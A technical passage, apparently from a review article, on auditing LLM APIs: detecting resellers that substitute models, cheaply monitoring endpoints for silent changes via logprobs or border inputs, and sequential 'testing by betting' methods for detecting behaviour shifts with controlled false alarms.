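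One audit of 24 endpoints first used a fingerprinting program, which sends each endpoint a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. The audit then used Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two batches of answers come from the same distribution, on mathematics questions, science questions and harmful requests. The test rejected equality in 40 of 66 cases, while chance alone would produce about three rejections at the 5 per cent level.

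The rejections are strong evidence that many of these endpoints differed from the official ones, but the fingerprints are less reliable evidence of which model was running. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet its accuracy on the 2025 AIME was only 2 to 8 points below that of the official GPT-5. A model that small is unlikely to do so well on competition mathematics. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the resellers used different models for different requests.

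Zhang and colleagues also tried both methods on six endpoints where they knew which model was running. Model Equality Testing missed 18.7 per cent of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent of the cases without one. The fingerprinting program missed 5 per cent and wrongly flagged 3 per cent.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much cheaper test for relays, services that forward requests to other companies' models. This test, too, needs only text and a trusted reference endpoint. The auditor asks the relay to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. The auditor sends five such prompts 50 times each. For each prompt, the test compares the frequency of each option in the relay's answers with its frequency in 1,000 stored reference answers. It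 then combines the five prompts' p-values, giving most weight to the smallest. For example, one p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 produce a combined value of 0.005.

In controlled tests with 16 models, this method clearly separated honest service from full substitution in all 240 possible pairings. The estimated cost of an audit, calculated for four models, ranged from $0.003 to $0.048. The tests did not include live relays, so they do not show how common substitution is. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reduces the cost further by using single-token answers.

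### Honest hosts also differ

A test can also reject an honest host because of its default settings or system prompt. Miao and colleagues changed such settings while keeping the model the same. When they told DeepSeek's model to answer directly, in lower case or in the JSON data format, their test rejected equality in at least 99 per cent of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was often less sensitive, and passed at least 69 per cent of the time after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt.

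An auditor who wants to detect only a substituted model therefore has to allow for the many legitimate settings under which the advertised model might run. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for open models whose weights the auditor can run locally. It measures how improbable each answer is under the advertised model. A different setting tends to shift the improbability of all answers together, so the method adjusts one temperature for the whole batch to cancel most of that shift. It then counts the answers that are still extremely improbable. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the same procedure on local answers produced with 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the test raises an alarm if more than 7 of 200 answers are extremely improbable.

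In a test of this method on 26 endpoints that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check, no endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9 per cent. The rate depended heavily on which settings the audit counted as legitimate. When the audit left out settings that discourage repetition, the Qwen developer's own endpoint failed 27 per cent of audits.

With 200 requests, Mei and colleagues' method detected a 10 per cent substitution by a closely related model between 33 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the advertised model and the length of the answers. The MMD and rank tests never detected it once they had to tolerate the same range of settings. Mei and colleagues used adapted versions of both tests to compare them with their own method, so the comparison may understate what the older tests can do. Their method almost never detected when a host replaced some of Qwen3.8's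 long answers with ones that the previous version had produced on the developer's own platform.

### Why a difference is not harm and a pass is not proof

A rejection means that the distributions differ, not that users are worse off, since an update that corrects errors can also cause one. When Gao and colleagues compared MMD with accuracy on programming tasks, differences in one explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the other. In several cases the MMD was large although both versions solved fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks, because they failed in different ways.

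A small p-value doesn't mean the difference is large. In a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 250 texts per sample, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions must be about 12 percentage points to be significant at the 5 per cent level. With the 22,000 texts per sample that Dima and colleagues used, 1.3 points are enough. After a significant result, the auditor should estimate how large the difference is and grade the stored answers for whatever matters to users, such as accuracy or refusals.

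A pass applies only to the prompts in the test. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash through three resellers. At all three, the model had the right fingerprint and passed Model Equality Testing on mathematics problems. But it failed the same test on harmful requests, and its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent, compared with 84 per cent through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off.

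A pass is also more reassuring when the test has more power. Suppose that 30 per cent of hosts secretly serve an 8-bit version of Mistral 7B, and that the test detects this version 30 per cent of the time, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Of 1,000 hosts, 210 serving the 8-bit version and 665 honest ones would pass. A host that passes would still have a 24 per cent chance of serving the 8-bit version, only slightly below the 30 per cent chance before the test. If the cheating hosts used a 4-bit version, which the test detects 89 per cent of the time, that chance would fall to 5 per cent.

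An auditor who reports "no difference" should therefore report which differences the test would probably have found. With an open model, the auditor can compress or retrain a local copy and count how often the test detects the change. With a closed model, the auditor can replace 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the stored answers with another model's answers to the same prompts. Both checks use the audit's own prompts and sample size, which matters because the test's power to detect changes varies so much between models. They measure the power of a single comparison. An auditor who repeats the test every week also has to control the false alarms that build up.

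## How can an endpoint be checked every hour at low cost?

Running a benchmark every hour is too expensive for most auditors. DailyBench cost $5 a day for four rounds of tests on five models, or about 25 cents per model per round. At that price, hourly testing would cost about $2,200 a year for one model and more than $400,000 a year for the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues later monitored.

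Most of that money pays for text the auditor doesn't need. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model has changed can send almost any prompt, since an update usually shifts answers to unrelated prompts too. With the cheapest methods, the auditor sends a prompt as short as one token and checks only the first token of the answer.

### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues' first method, logprob tracking, works on endpoints that return logprobs:

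1. The auditor sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the logprobs of the most probable candidates. Depending on the provider, the API returns between 5 and 20 of them.
2. The auditor repeats the request to collect two batches of responses, one older and one newer.
3. For each candidate token, the auditor averages the logprob within each batch. If a token is missing from one response, the lowest logprob in that response takes its place, since the true value cannot be higher.
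4. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two batches over all m tokens: S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.
5. A permutation test turns S into a p-value, as with the MMD.

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the older batch and −0.55, −1.00 and −3.35 in the newer one. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35, so their average, S, is 0.20. If 8 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.20, the p-value is 0.008.

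The choice of prompt hardly matters. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, performed only about 1 per cent better than the shortest.

The TinyChange benchmark tests how small a change the method can detect. It turns one open model into 58 altered versions. Some versions receive between 1 and 512 steps of further training on real chatbot conversations. Others are pruned, which removes between about a thousandth and all of their weights, or have random noise added to every weight. The researchers made 290 versions from five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They mixed their prompts with simulated traffic so that the logprobs fluctuated as they would on a busy server.

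The detectors are compared by ROC AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher value to two batches from different versions than to two batches from the same version. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs are for one answer to every prompt each hour.

| Method | Prompts | ROC AUC | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected | Cost per year |
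|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| Small benchmark | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

Logprob tracking costs less than a two-thousandth as much as the algebra questions. It may not be more accurate overall, because the 95 per cent intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 for logprob tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra questions).

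All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. In one small Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Logprob tracking can detect one step of ordinary fine-tuning, but a provider could use LoRA to adjust a model in a way that is much harder to detect.

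The annual price of $0.14 covers one request an hour, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Each test in the experiments compared ten responses with ten others, so at one request an hour an auditor needs ten hours to collect a new batch. Collecting ten new responses every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

### What four months of logprobs showed

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. For each hour, they calculated S by comparing two adjacent windows of 24 responses. Only the providers knew when an endpoint had really changed, so the team could not measure how many alarms were false or how many changes it missed. Instead, the team set a strict rule that raised an alarm only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

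Both conditions are demanding. An S of 1.0 means that the candidates' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. Twelve standard deviations is a reasonable threshold because the endpoints' monitoring periods add up to almost 43 years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. Even if the noise followed a normal distribution, about 500 of those comparisons would exceed three standard deviations by chance.

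The rule identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Total years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

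Open-weight models account for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. This is partly because the study included more of them, but their rate was also higher. OpenAI, Azure and xAI together had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 years of monitoring, or about 0.3 a year per endpoint. The other providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1 a year. A host can change how it serves an open model even though anyone can download the weights and keep them unchanged.

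The lack of detected changes at OpenAI is only limited evidence that its endpoints were stable. If they changed 0.4 times a year on average, 6.9 years of monitoring would still have a 6 per cent chance of finding no change. Smaller changes would not have triggered the alarm.

No provider confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some providers in June and July 2025 about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model, so there were probably 35 separate changes. At least one, at Chutes, may have been trivial. The text of the candidate tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that splits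 text into tokens.

The audit sent requests every hour, but it could not detect a fault within an hour. After a lasting change, S keeps rising for a day, until the newer window contains only responses from after the change. A two-hour fault affects only 2 of the 24 responses, so S reaches a twelfth of the value it would reach if the fault lasted. To push S above 1.0, such a fault would have to shift the logprobs by 12 on average, which means multiplying or dividing the probabilities by more than 160,000. The audit therefore had almost no chance of detecting short faults.

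### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, for the highest score. At temperature 0, small fluctuations on the server determine which of these tokens is returned, so repeated requests return a mixture. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the endpoint then returns the same token every time.

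The temperature formula shows why such prompts are sensitive. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of T = 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect the change. At T = 0.01, the probability rises to 73 per cent, and at T = 0.001 to 99.995 per cent.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. How easily an auditor can detect a small update depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, which compares the shift in the answer probabilities with the random variation between answers. If only two tokens matter, their formula simplifies to

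SNR² = p(1 − p)(Δ/T)²

where p is the probability of one of the tokens and Δ is the rate at which the update changes the gap between their scores. Lowering the temperature makes 1/T² larger. But if one token leads by a gap g, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like exp(−g/T), which outweighs the growth of 1/T². If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4. With k for the number of tokens that share the highest score, the result is:

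- if k = 1, SNR² → 0 as T → 0;
- if k ≥ 2, SNR² → ∞ as T → 0.

Chauvin and colleagues call this a phase transition. The second line holds only if the update affects the tied tokens differently, which almost every update does. The best possible test detects an update of size ε from n answers about 80 per cent of the time when ε√n × SNR is 2.5 and the false alarm rate is 5 per cent. Doubling the SNR therefore cuts the number of answers the auditor needs to a quarter.

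In theory, two scores should almost never be exactly equal. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they find to rounding and server noise, so border inputs depend on how a company serves a model as well as on the model itself. In one search, they found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API but none in almost 15,000 requests for the same model on Amazon Bedrock. If a server always added numbers in the same order, near ties would always resolve the same way, and the auditor might find no border inputs. On such a server, the auditor would only need to check that each answer stayed identical.

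Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit as the temperature falls towards 0, but many endpoints don't match that limit at exactly 0. Providers may have written special rules for temperature 0, so an auditor should not switch between 0 and a very low temperature during an audit.

### Finding border inputs and testing them

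The auditor finds border inputs by trial and error, sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that produce at least two different answers. Three attempts reveal a prompt with two equally likely answers 75 per cent of the time. Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 131 of the cheaper endpoints on OpenRouter and found at least one border input on 73 per cent of them with 1,000 prompts per endpoint. The figure rose to 78 per cent when they used 2,000 prompts and included models that must reason before answering. Between 66 and 69 per cent had the five border inputs that the full method uses. In an earlier set of 93 endpoints, only 53 had any.

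Each endpoint needs its own search for border inputs. A border input for a model at one host was more likely than other prompts to be a border input for the same model at another host (odds ratio 2.4), but hardly more likely to be one for a different model (odds ratio 1.07).

The simplest way to detect a change is to compare the set of tokens in the new answers with the set in the reference sample. If a token appears in one but not the other, the test reports a change. Chauvin and colleagues call the set of possible tokens the support, and assume that all k tied tokens are equally likely. If nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm with n₁ reference answers and n₂ new ones is at most

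k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

For two tied tokens, 50 reference answers and 3 new ones, this bound is 2(1/2)⁵⁰ + 2(1/2)³, or about 25 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from the new answers, because all three will be the same token a quarter of the time. An hourly check of one prompt would raise about six false alarms a day. If the check used five prompts and raised an alarm when any of them showed a mismatch, 76 per cent of checks would raise a false alarm. Ten new answers per prompt would lower the bound for one prompt to 0.2 per cent, but would cost more than three times as much.

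The version Chauvin and colleagues used on live endpoints averages over five prompts instead. For each prompt, it calculates the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' frequencies in the reference and new answers. If the reference answers are split evenly between two tokens, the distance for three new answers is 1/6 when they split two to one and 1/2 when they are all the same. On an unchanged endpoint, the average over five such prompts reaches 1/2 only if every prompt returns three identical answers, which happens about once in 1,000 checks.

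Chauvin and colleagues also required the change to persist, with the average distance staying below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. If the answers are independent of each other, chance would almost never produce that pattern. But the rule can miss real changes. When a prompt whose answers were evenly split between two tokens starts returning only one of them, the distance is exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold. If 54 per cent of the reference answers already contained that token, the distance is only 0.46. The rule is better at detecting changes that introduce new tokens, such as the replacement of one model with another.

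On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the border-input method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, which pays for 15 new answers every hour. Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, the next-best method that needs only text, reached 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67 a year. The border-input method also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87. Five prompts with ten answers each worked better than one prompt with 50 answers.

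### Eight changes in 23 days

In their live test, Chauvin and colleagues sent border inputs to the 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026 and identified persistent changes at eight of them. Hourly requests would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, because these endpoints were cheap.

Together AI disclosed one of these changes in its public changelog, so it was not a silent update. On 29 January, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that two changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may have been similar, because Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version on 23 January. This is only a guess, since Together AI's changelog does not cover other hosts.

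Eight changes in 23 days amount to about 2.4 a year per endpoint, almost three times the rate in the logprob study. This does not show that changes became more common, because eight is a small number and the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules. The Together AI case shows that the method can detect a real replacement on a commercial endpoint, but the other seven changes have not been confirmed.

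### Stability Monitor

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid the search for border inputs by sending the same fixed prompts to every endpoint. Their system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 short requests per round and turns the first token of each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. For each prompt, it compares two rounds by their energy distance:

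energy distance = 2 × average distance between the rounds − average distance within round one − average distance within round two

The test statistic resembles the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) but uses distances instead of similarities. To compare each new round with a baseline round, the system adds up the results for all prompts and calculates a p-value with a permutation test. It accumulates evidence over time, and when the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and uses the latest round as the new baseline.

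Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves, running one round an hour. It detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and 8-bit compression in the first round after each change. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, detection took 18 rounds, or 14,400 requests. The system raised no false alarms, but they do not report how many rounds they ran without a change, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

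They publish no price per endpoint. If each request used ten input and ten output tokens, a round would cost 12 cents at the token prices used for logprob tracking. Running a round every four hours would cost about $260 a year, over 100 times as much as hourly checks with border inputs. A round usually takes about ten minutes, but strict rate limits or a slow endpoint can extend it to several hours.

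The more expensive check produces a record that is easier to compare across hosts and over time. Border inputs may stop working after an update, and Leshin and colleagues point out that the auditor may then have to find new ones. This costs little, since Chauvin and colleagues paid less than half a cent per endpoint for the initial setup. The larger drawback is that results from the new inputs cannot be compared directly with the earlier results.

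In November 2025, Stability Monitor tracked the open-weight model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at several hosts. It recorded no changes at Moonshot, the model's developer, but raised an alarm in almost every round at DeepInfra. DeepInfra probably didn't update the model every few hours. A host that spreads requests over servers with different hardware or software can produce a different mixture of answers in every round, and Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell a change from constant instability. Logprob tracking would probably have raised few alarms there, because its threshold rises with the endpoint's usual variation, but it could have missed a real update hidden in that variation.

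A provider confirmed one of the alarms. Stability Monitor reported a change at Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail said it had switched to another hardware provider after a server failed.

Tests designed to check a model's identity could also be run repeatedly, with the endpoint's own earlier answers as the reference. The multiple-choice test by Miao and colleagues usually uses 250 requests, but with only 50 it still made the right decision about 98 per cent of the time for one DeepSeek model and 92 per cent for one GLM model. Running the 50-request version every hour would cost about $5 to $84 a year, depending on the model. But the accuracy figures are for complete replacement by another model, which is much easier to detect than most of the changes in TinyChange.

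### What the first token cannot reveal

| Method | Access it needs | Approximate yearly cost per endpoint | Small changes it detected | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | $0.14 for one request an hour | One step of fine-tuning | Endpoints without logprobs; faults of a few hours |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature 0 | $2.20 for 15 requests an hour | One step of fine-tuning, a little less reliably | Endpoints without border inputs; hidden reasoning |
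| Stability Monitor | Text | $260 for 800 requests every four hours | 8-bit compression at once; a slight temperature change after 18 rounds | Unstable endpoints, where alarms are constant |

The cost estimates assume the same token prices for all three methods. Some APIs reject requests for only one token of output, which raises the costs.

Models that reason before they answer are a growing problem for these methods. If the API returns the reasoning, the auditor can use its first word, as Chauvin and colleagues do with border inputs. They could not monitor OpenAI's two gpt-oss models this way on Amazon Bedrock because Bedrock hid the reasoning. Stability Monitor discards the reasoning and uses the first token of the answer, which also depends on the reasoning before it.

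Asking the API to turn off reasoning doesn't always work. *One Token Is Enough* found 14 combinations of model and provider where some responses contained reasoning anyway. Some leading chat models used 40 to 60 output tokens for a one-word answer without showing any reasoning. An auditor should record the number of tokens the API charges for, because it may be the only sign that the model generated hidden tokens before the visible one.

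Repeating the same short prompt could also miss a change if the provider stored the answer and replayed it. *One Token Is Enough* looked for this in 2,040 cases where a model had given the same answer every time, and found none with the nearly instant responses that replaying would produce.

A change can also leave the first token unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider shortening answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. They consider such changes rare because most realistic changes affect the first token. That is plausible for changes to the weights, but less so for changes to the rest of a deployed system. The prompt "x" would probably not have revealed the fault in how OpenAI encoded images for GPT-6 Sol, and it would probably not reveal a new filter that reacts only to dangerous requests.

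These checks can also miss faults that affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. At that rate, only two or three of the 15 answers in a border-input check would come from the faulty servers. In logprob tracking, the average would move by 16 per cent of the fault's full effect, so S would exceed 1.0 only if the fault shifted the logprobs by more than 6 on average.

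When any of these methods raises an alarm, the auditor still has to run a panel of real questions and compare the answers with stored ones to learn how the change affects users.

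## How can repeated checks detect a change in behaviour without too many false alarms?

A test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of comparisons where nothing has changed. An auditor who runs one such test a day for 30 days, on fresh answers each time, has a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰). Even at a stricter level, false alarms can be frequent when there are many endpoints. Hourly tests at the 0.1 per cent level on the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored would produce about 4.5 false alarms a day (189 × 24 × 0.001).

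Repeated tests on overlapping data also raise too many false alarms. After every new observation, Li reran a z-test on a rolling window of data. This test measures how many standard errors an average lies from its expected value. At the 5 per cent level, it raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams that never changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

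The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms across a fixed number of tests, but it doesn't work for an audit with no end date. A very high threshold, such as the 12 standard deviations in the logprob study, prevents most false alarms but has no stated error rate. Testing by betting guarantees a limit on the chance of a false alarm, however often the auditor checks.

### Testing by betting

The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Before each answer arrives, the auditor decides how much each possible result will multiply the wealth. For the bet to be fair, the expected multiplier must be at most 1 if nothing has changed. The auditor stakes the whole wealth on each answer, so the wealth is the product of all the multipliers so far. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes this as buying a share for $1, collecting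 its payoff and reinvesting all of it.

Suppose a system has always refused 10 per cent of a certain kind of request, and the auditor suspects that the rate has risen to 20 per cent. A good multiplier for each result is its probability under the suspected rate divided by its probability under the old rate. This is 0.20/0.10 = 2 for a refusal and 0.80/0.90 = 8/9 for any other answer. A refusal followed by two other answers takes the wealth from 1 to 2, then to 1.78 and 1.58. If the rate is still 10 per cent, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average.

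If the rate has doubled, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

g = 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(8/9) = 0.0444

per query. The auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, which takes about ln 20 / 0.0444 = 67 queries. The number varies a lot, and about one audit in five would need more than 100. A conventional test with a single look would need about 70 answers for an 80 per cent chance of detection. It costs about the same, but the auditor would have to wait for all 70 and could not simply continue if the result was unclear.

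The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality. If nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the auditor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. No stopping rule can turn fair bets into an expected profit, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. If the wealth reaches 20 with probability q, those cases alone contribute at least 20q to the expected wealth, so q is at most 1/20, or 5 per cent. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called the result the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with one unit and plays for the casino's entire capital has little chance of winning it.

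Statisticians call this kind of wealth process an e-process. It is never negative, and if nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the auditor stops. In the refusal example, the chance of a false alarm is actually about 4 per cent, because the last refusal usually raises the wealth above 20, not exactly to 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an auditor with a fixed end date can use a threshold below 1/α and keep the same guarantee.

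The auditor can check the wealth after every answer, stop early or continue, and choose the next question based on earlier answers, as long as they fix each bet before seeing the answer. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this freedom to look for groups of cases in which a model fails.

A badly chosen bet can miss a real change. With multipliers of 2 and 8/9, the wealth tends to grow only if the refusal rate is above 14.5 per cent. If the rate rose from 10 to 14 per cent, the wealth would keep shrinking and the auditor would probably never notice. A bet designed for a rise to 15 per cent would detect one, but only after about 245 queries. An auditor who doesn't know how large the change will be can divide the starting wealth between several bets, because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. If the auditor puts half the wealth on each of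 these two bets, detecting a doubled rate takes at most about 16 queries longer than with the first bet alone.

### A test that learns how to bet

For most behaviours the auditor cannot write down the suspected change in advance. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let a small neural network learn the bet from the answers. The auditor sends each prompt to both the baseline model and the current one. A scoring function gives each answer a behaviour score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The network, φ, turns each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. If b is the baseline model's score and b′ the current model's, the multiplier is

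(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where ε is a tolerance, which is zero if the auditor wants to detect any change at all. If both models have the same distribution of scores and ε = 0, the expected multiplier is 1, whatever the network has learned. The bet remains fair because the network trains only on earlier batches.

Suppose the current model has become more toxic, and the network has learned to output 0.1 for harmless answers and −0.1 for toxic ones. A harmless baseline answer paired with a toxic new one multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and the opposite pair multiplies it by 0.8. The first kind of pair is now more common, so the wealth grows.

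Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models by fine-tuning them on harmful answers, and saved ten versions of each during the process. They used Perspective API to score the models' continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. With up to 2,000 pairs of answers, the test detected the change almost 80 per cent of the time even in the versions of Llama 3 8B closest to the original. It needed fewer answers to detect versions that had moved further from the original.

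When both sets of answers came from the same unchanged model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent for all three models. The researchers also compared each of the ten altered versions of Llama 3 with itself. Nine had no false alarms, and the other had two in 24 runs (8 per cent), which could easily be chance.

They also reran an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every new batch. It raised false alarms in two of 24 runs for each of two models and in none for the third. The betting test raised one false alarm in total. A difference of three false alarms is weak evidence, and Li's 75 per cent shows the danger of repeated testing much more clearly.

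An outside auditor may run short of baseline answers, because once a provider replaces a closed model, only stored answers from the old version remain. Strictly, each stored answer can go into only one bet, because otherwise a few unusual answers would influence many bets. A test with 2,000 pairs therefore uses up 2,000 stored answers, so the auditor should collect a large reference sample while the old version is still available.

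### How much change to tolerate

A long audit with an exact test would eventually raise an alarm about a shift that no user would notice, such as one caused by new hardware. The alarm would be statistically correct, but it would waste the auditor's time and could unfairly embarrass the provider.

The tolerance ε prevents this by dividing the multiplier from every bet by exp(ε). With ε = 0.0038, this reduces the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 pairs. Only a difference large enough to outweigh that loss can cause an alarm. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of an alarm when the difference is no larger than ε. The difference is measured by how well networks of the chosen type can tell the two sets of scores apart.

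Richter and colleagues got the tolerance of 0.0038 by comparing Llama 3 8B with itself at different settings, including temperatures of 0.7 and 1.2. At that tolerance, the test detected all five versions they had fine-tuned on tasks unrelated to toxicity. The most toxic of these, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version trained to refuse less. Detection rates fell as the researchers raised the tolerance.

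For translation, the tolerance was the amount of change that adding a few examples to the prompt would cause. It was 0.0072 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.0604 for the 70-billion-parameter one, more than eight times as much. The test detected a difference between the smaller model and a specialised translation model in nearly every run after 100 samples. It detected no difference between the larger model and a larger version of the specialist in ten runs of up to 600 samples. A reasonable rule for setting the tolerance can therefore make an audit stricter for one model than for another.

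How much change is acceptable depends on what the change would do to people, so statistics can't determine it. The regulator should set this tolerance for a certified safety behaviour, and a product's developer should set it when the product is built on someone else's model. The provider under audit should not set it alone. Whoever sets the tolerance should publish it before the audit starts, because a tolerance chosen after the results are known could be set to make the system pass or fail.

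Expressing the tolerance in units that people understand also helps. Few regulators could defend a network distance of 0.0038. Richter and colleagues also found that some of their distance estimates kept rising as the network received more data. In the refusal example, the auditor could instead tolerate any rate up to 12 per cent. The multipliers become 0.20/0.12 = 1.67 and 0.80/0.88 = 0.91, and the expected multiplier is at most 1 for every tolerated rate. Detecting a rise to 20 per cent then takes about 116 queries instead of 67.

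Such a tolerance also protects against an error in the baseline. An estimate of 10 per cent from 500 reference answers has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. If the true old rate was 12 per cent but the auditor bets as if it were 10, the chance of a false alarm rises from about 4 to about 18 per cent.

### Restarting the evidence

The longer a system has been stable before it changes, the longer a single e-process takes to detect the change. After 500 queries at the old refusal rate, with 50 refusals, the wealth in the example is 2⁵⁰ × (8/9)⁴⁵⁰, or about 0.00000001. If the rate then doubles, the wealth first has to recover, so the alarm takes about 480 more queries, compared with 67 if the rate had doubled at the start. After 5,000 unchanged queries, it would take about 4,200 more.

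The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by discarding old losses. If Lₙ is the multiplier for answer n, the auditor tracks

Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

so that no bet ever starts with less than 1. This is equivalent to starting a new bet at every query and following the richest one. The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds the bets together instead, with Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

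*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extended both methods to cases where the auditor does not know the full distribution of answers before or after the change. An e-detector is a process whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of observations so far. It can grow over time because the auditor adds a unit of wealth at every step. If the auditor raises an alarm only when the process reaches 1/α, the expected number of observations before a false alarm is at least 1/α, because it cannot be smaller than the expected value of the process at the alarm.

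This is a weaker guarantee than Ville's. A detector with an average of 10,000 queries between false alarms will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually, and has roughly a 10 per cent chance of raising one within any 1,000 queries. In return, it detects a late change as quickly as an early one.

Shin and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the auditor starts each new bet with less wealth, so that the total starting wealth never exceeds 1. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, suggest starting the bet at query j with wealth 1/(j(j + 1)). The chance of ever raising a false alarm then stays below α, and the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table applies all three approaches to the refusal example, and the delays for the two that restart are upper estimates.

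| | One e-process | Restarts with shrinking wealth | CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | 20 | 20 | 10,000 |
| False alarms if nothing changes | At most a 5% chance, ever | At most a 5% chance, ever | At least 10,000 queries apart on average |
| Delay if the rate doubles at once | 67 queries | 83 queries | 207 queries |
| Delay after 500 unchanged queries | 480 queries | 350 queries | 207 queries |
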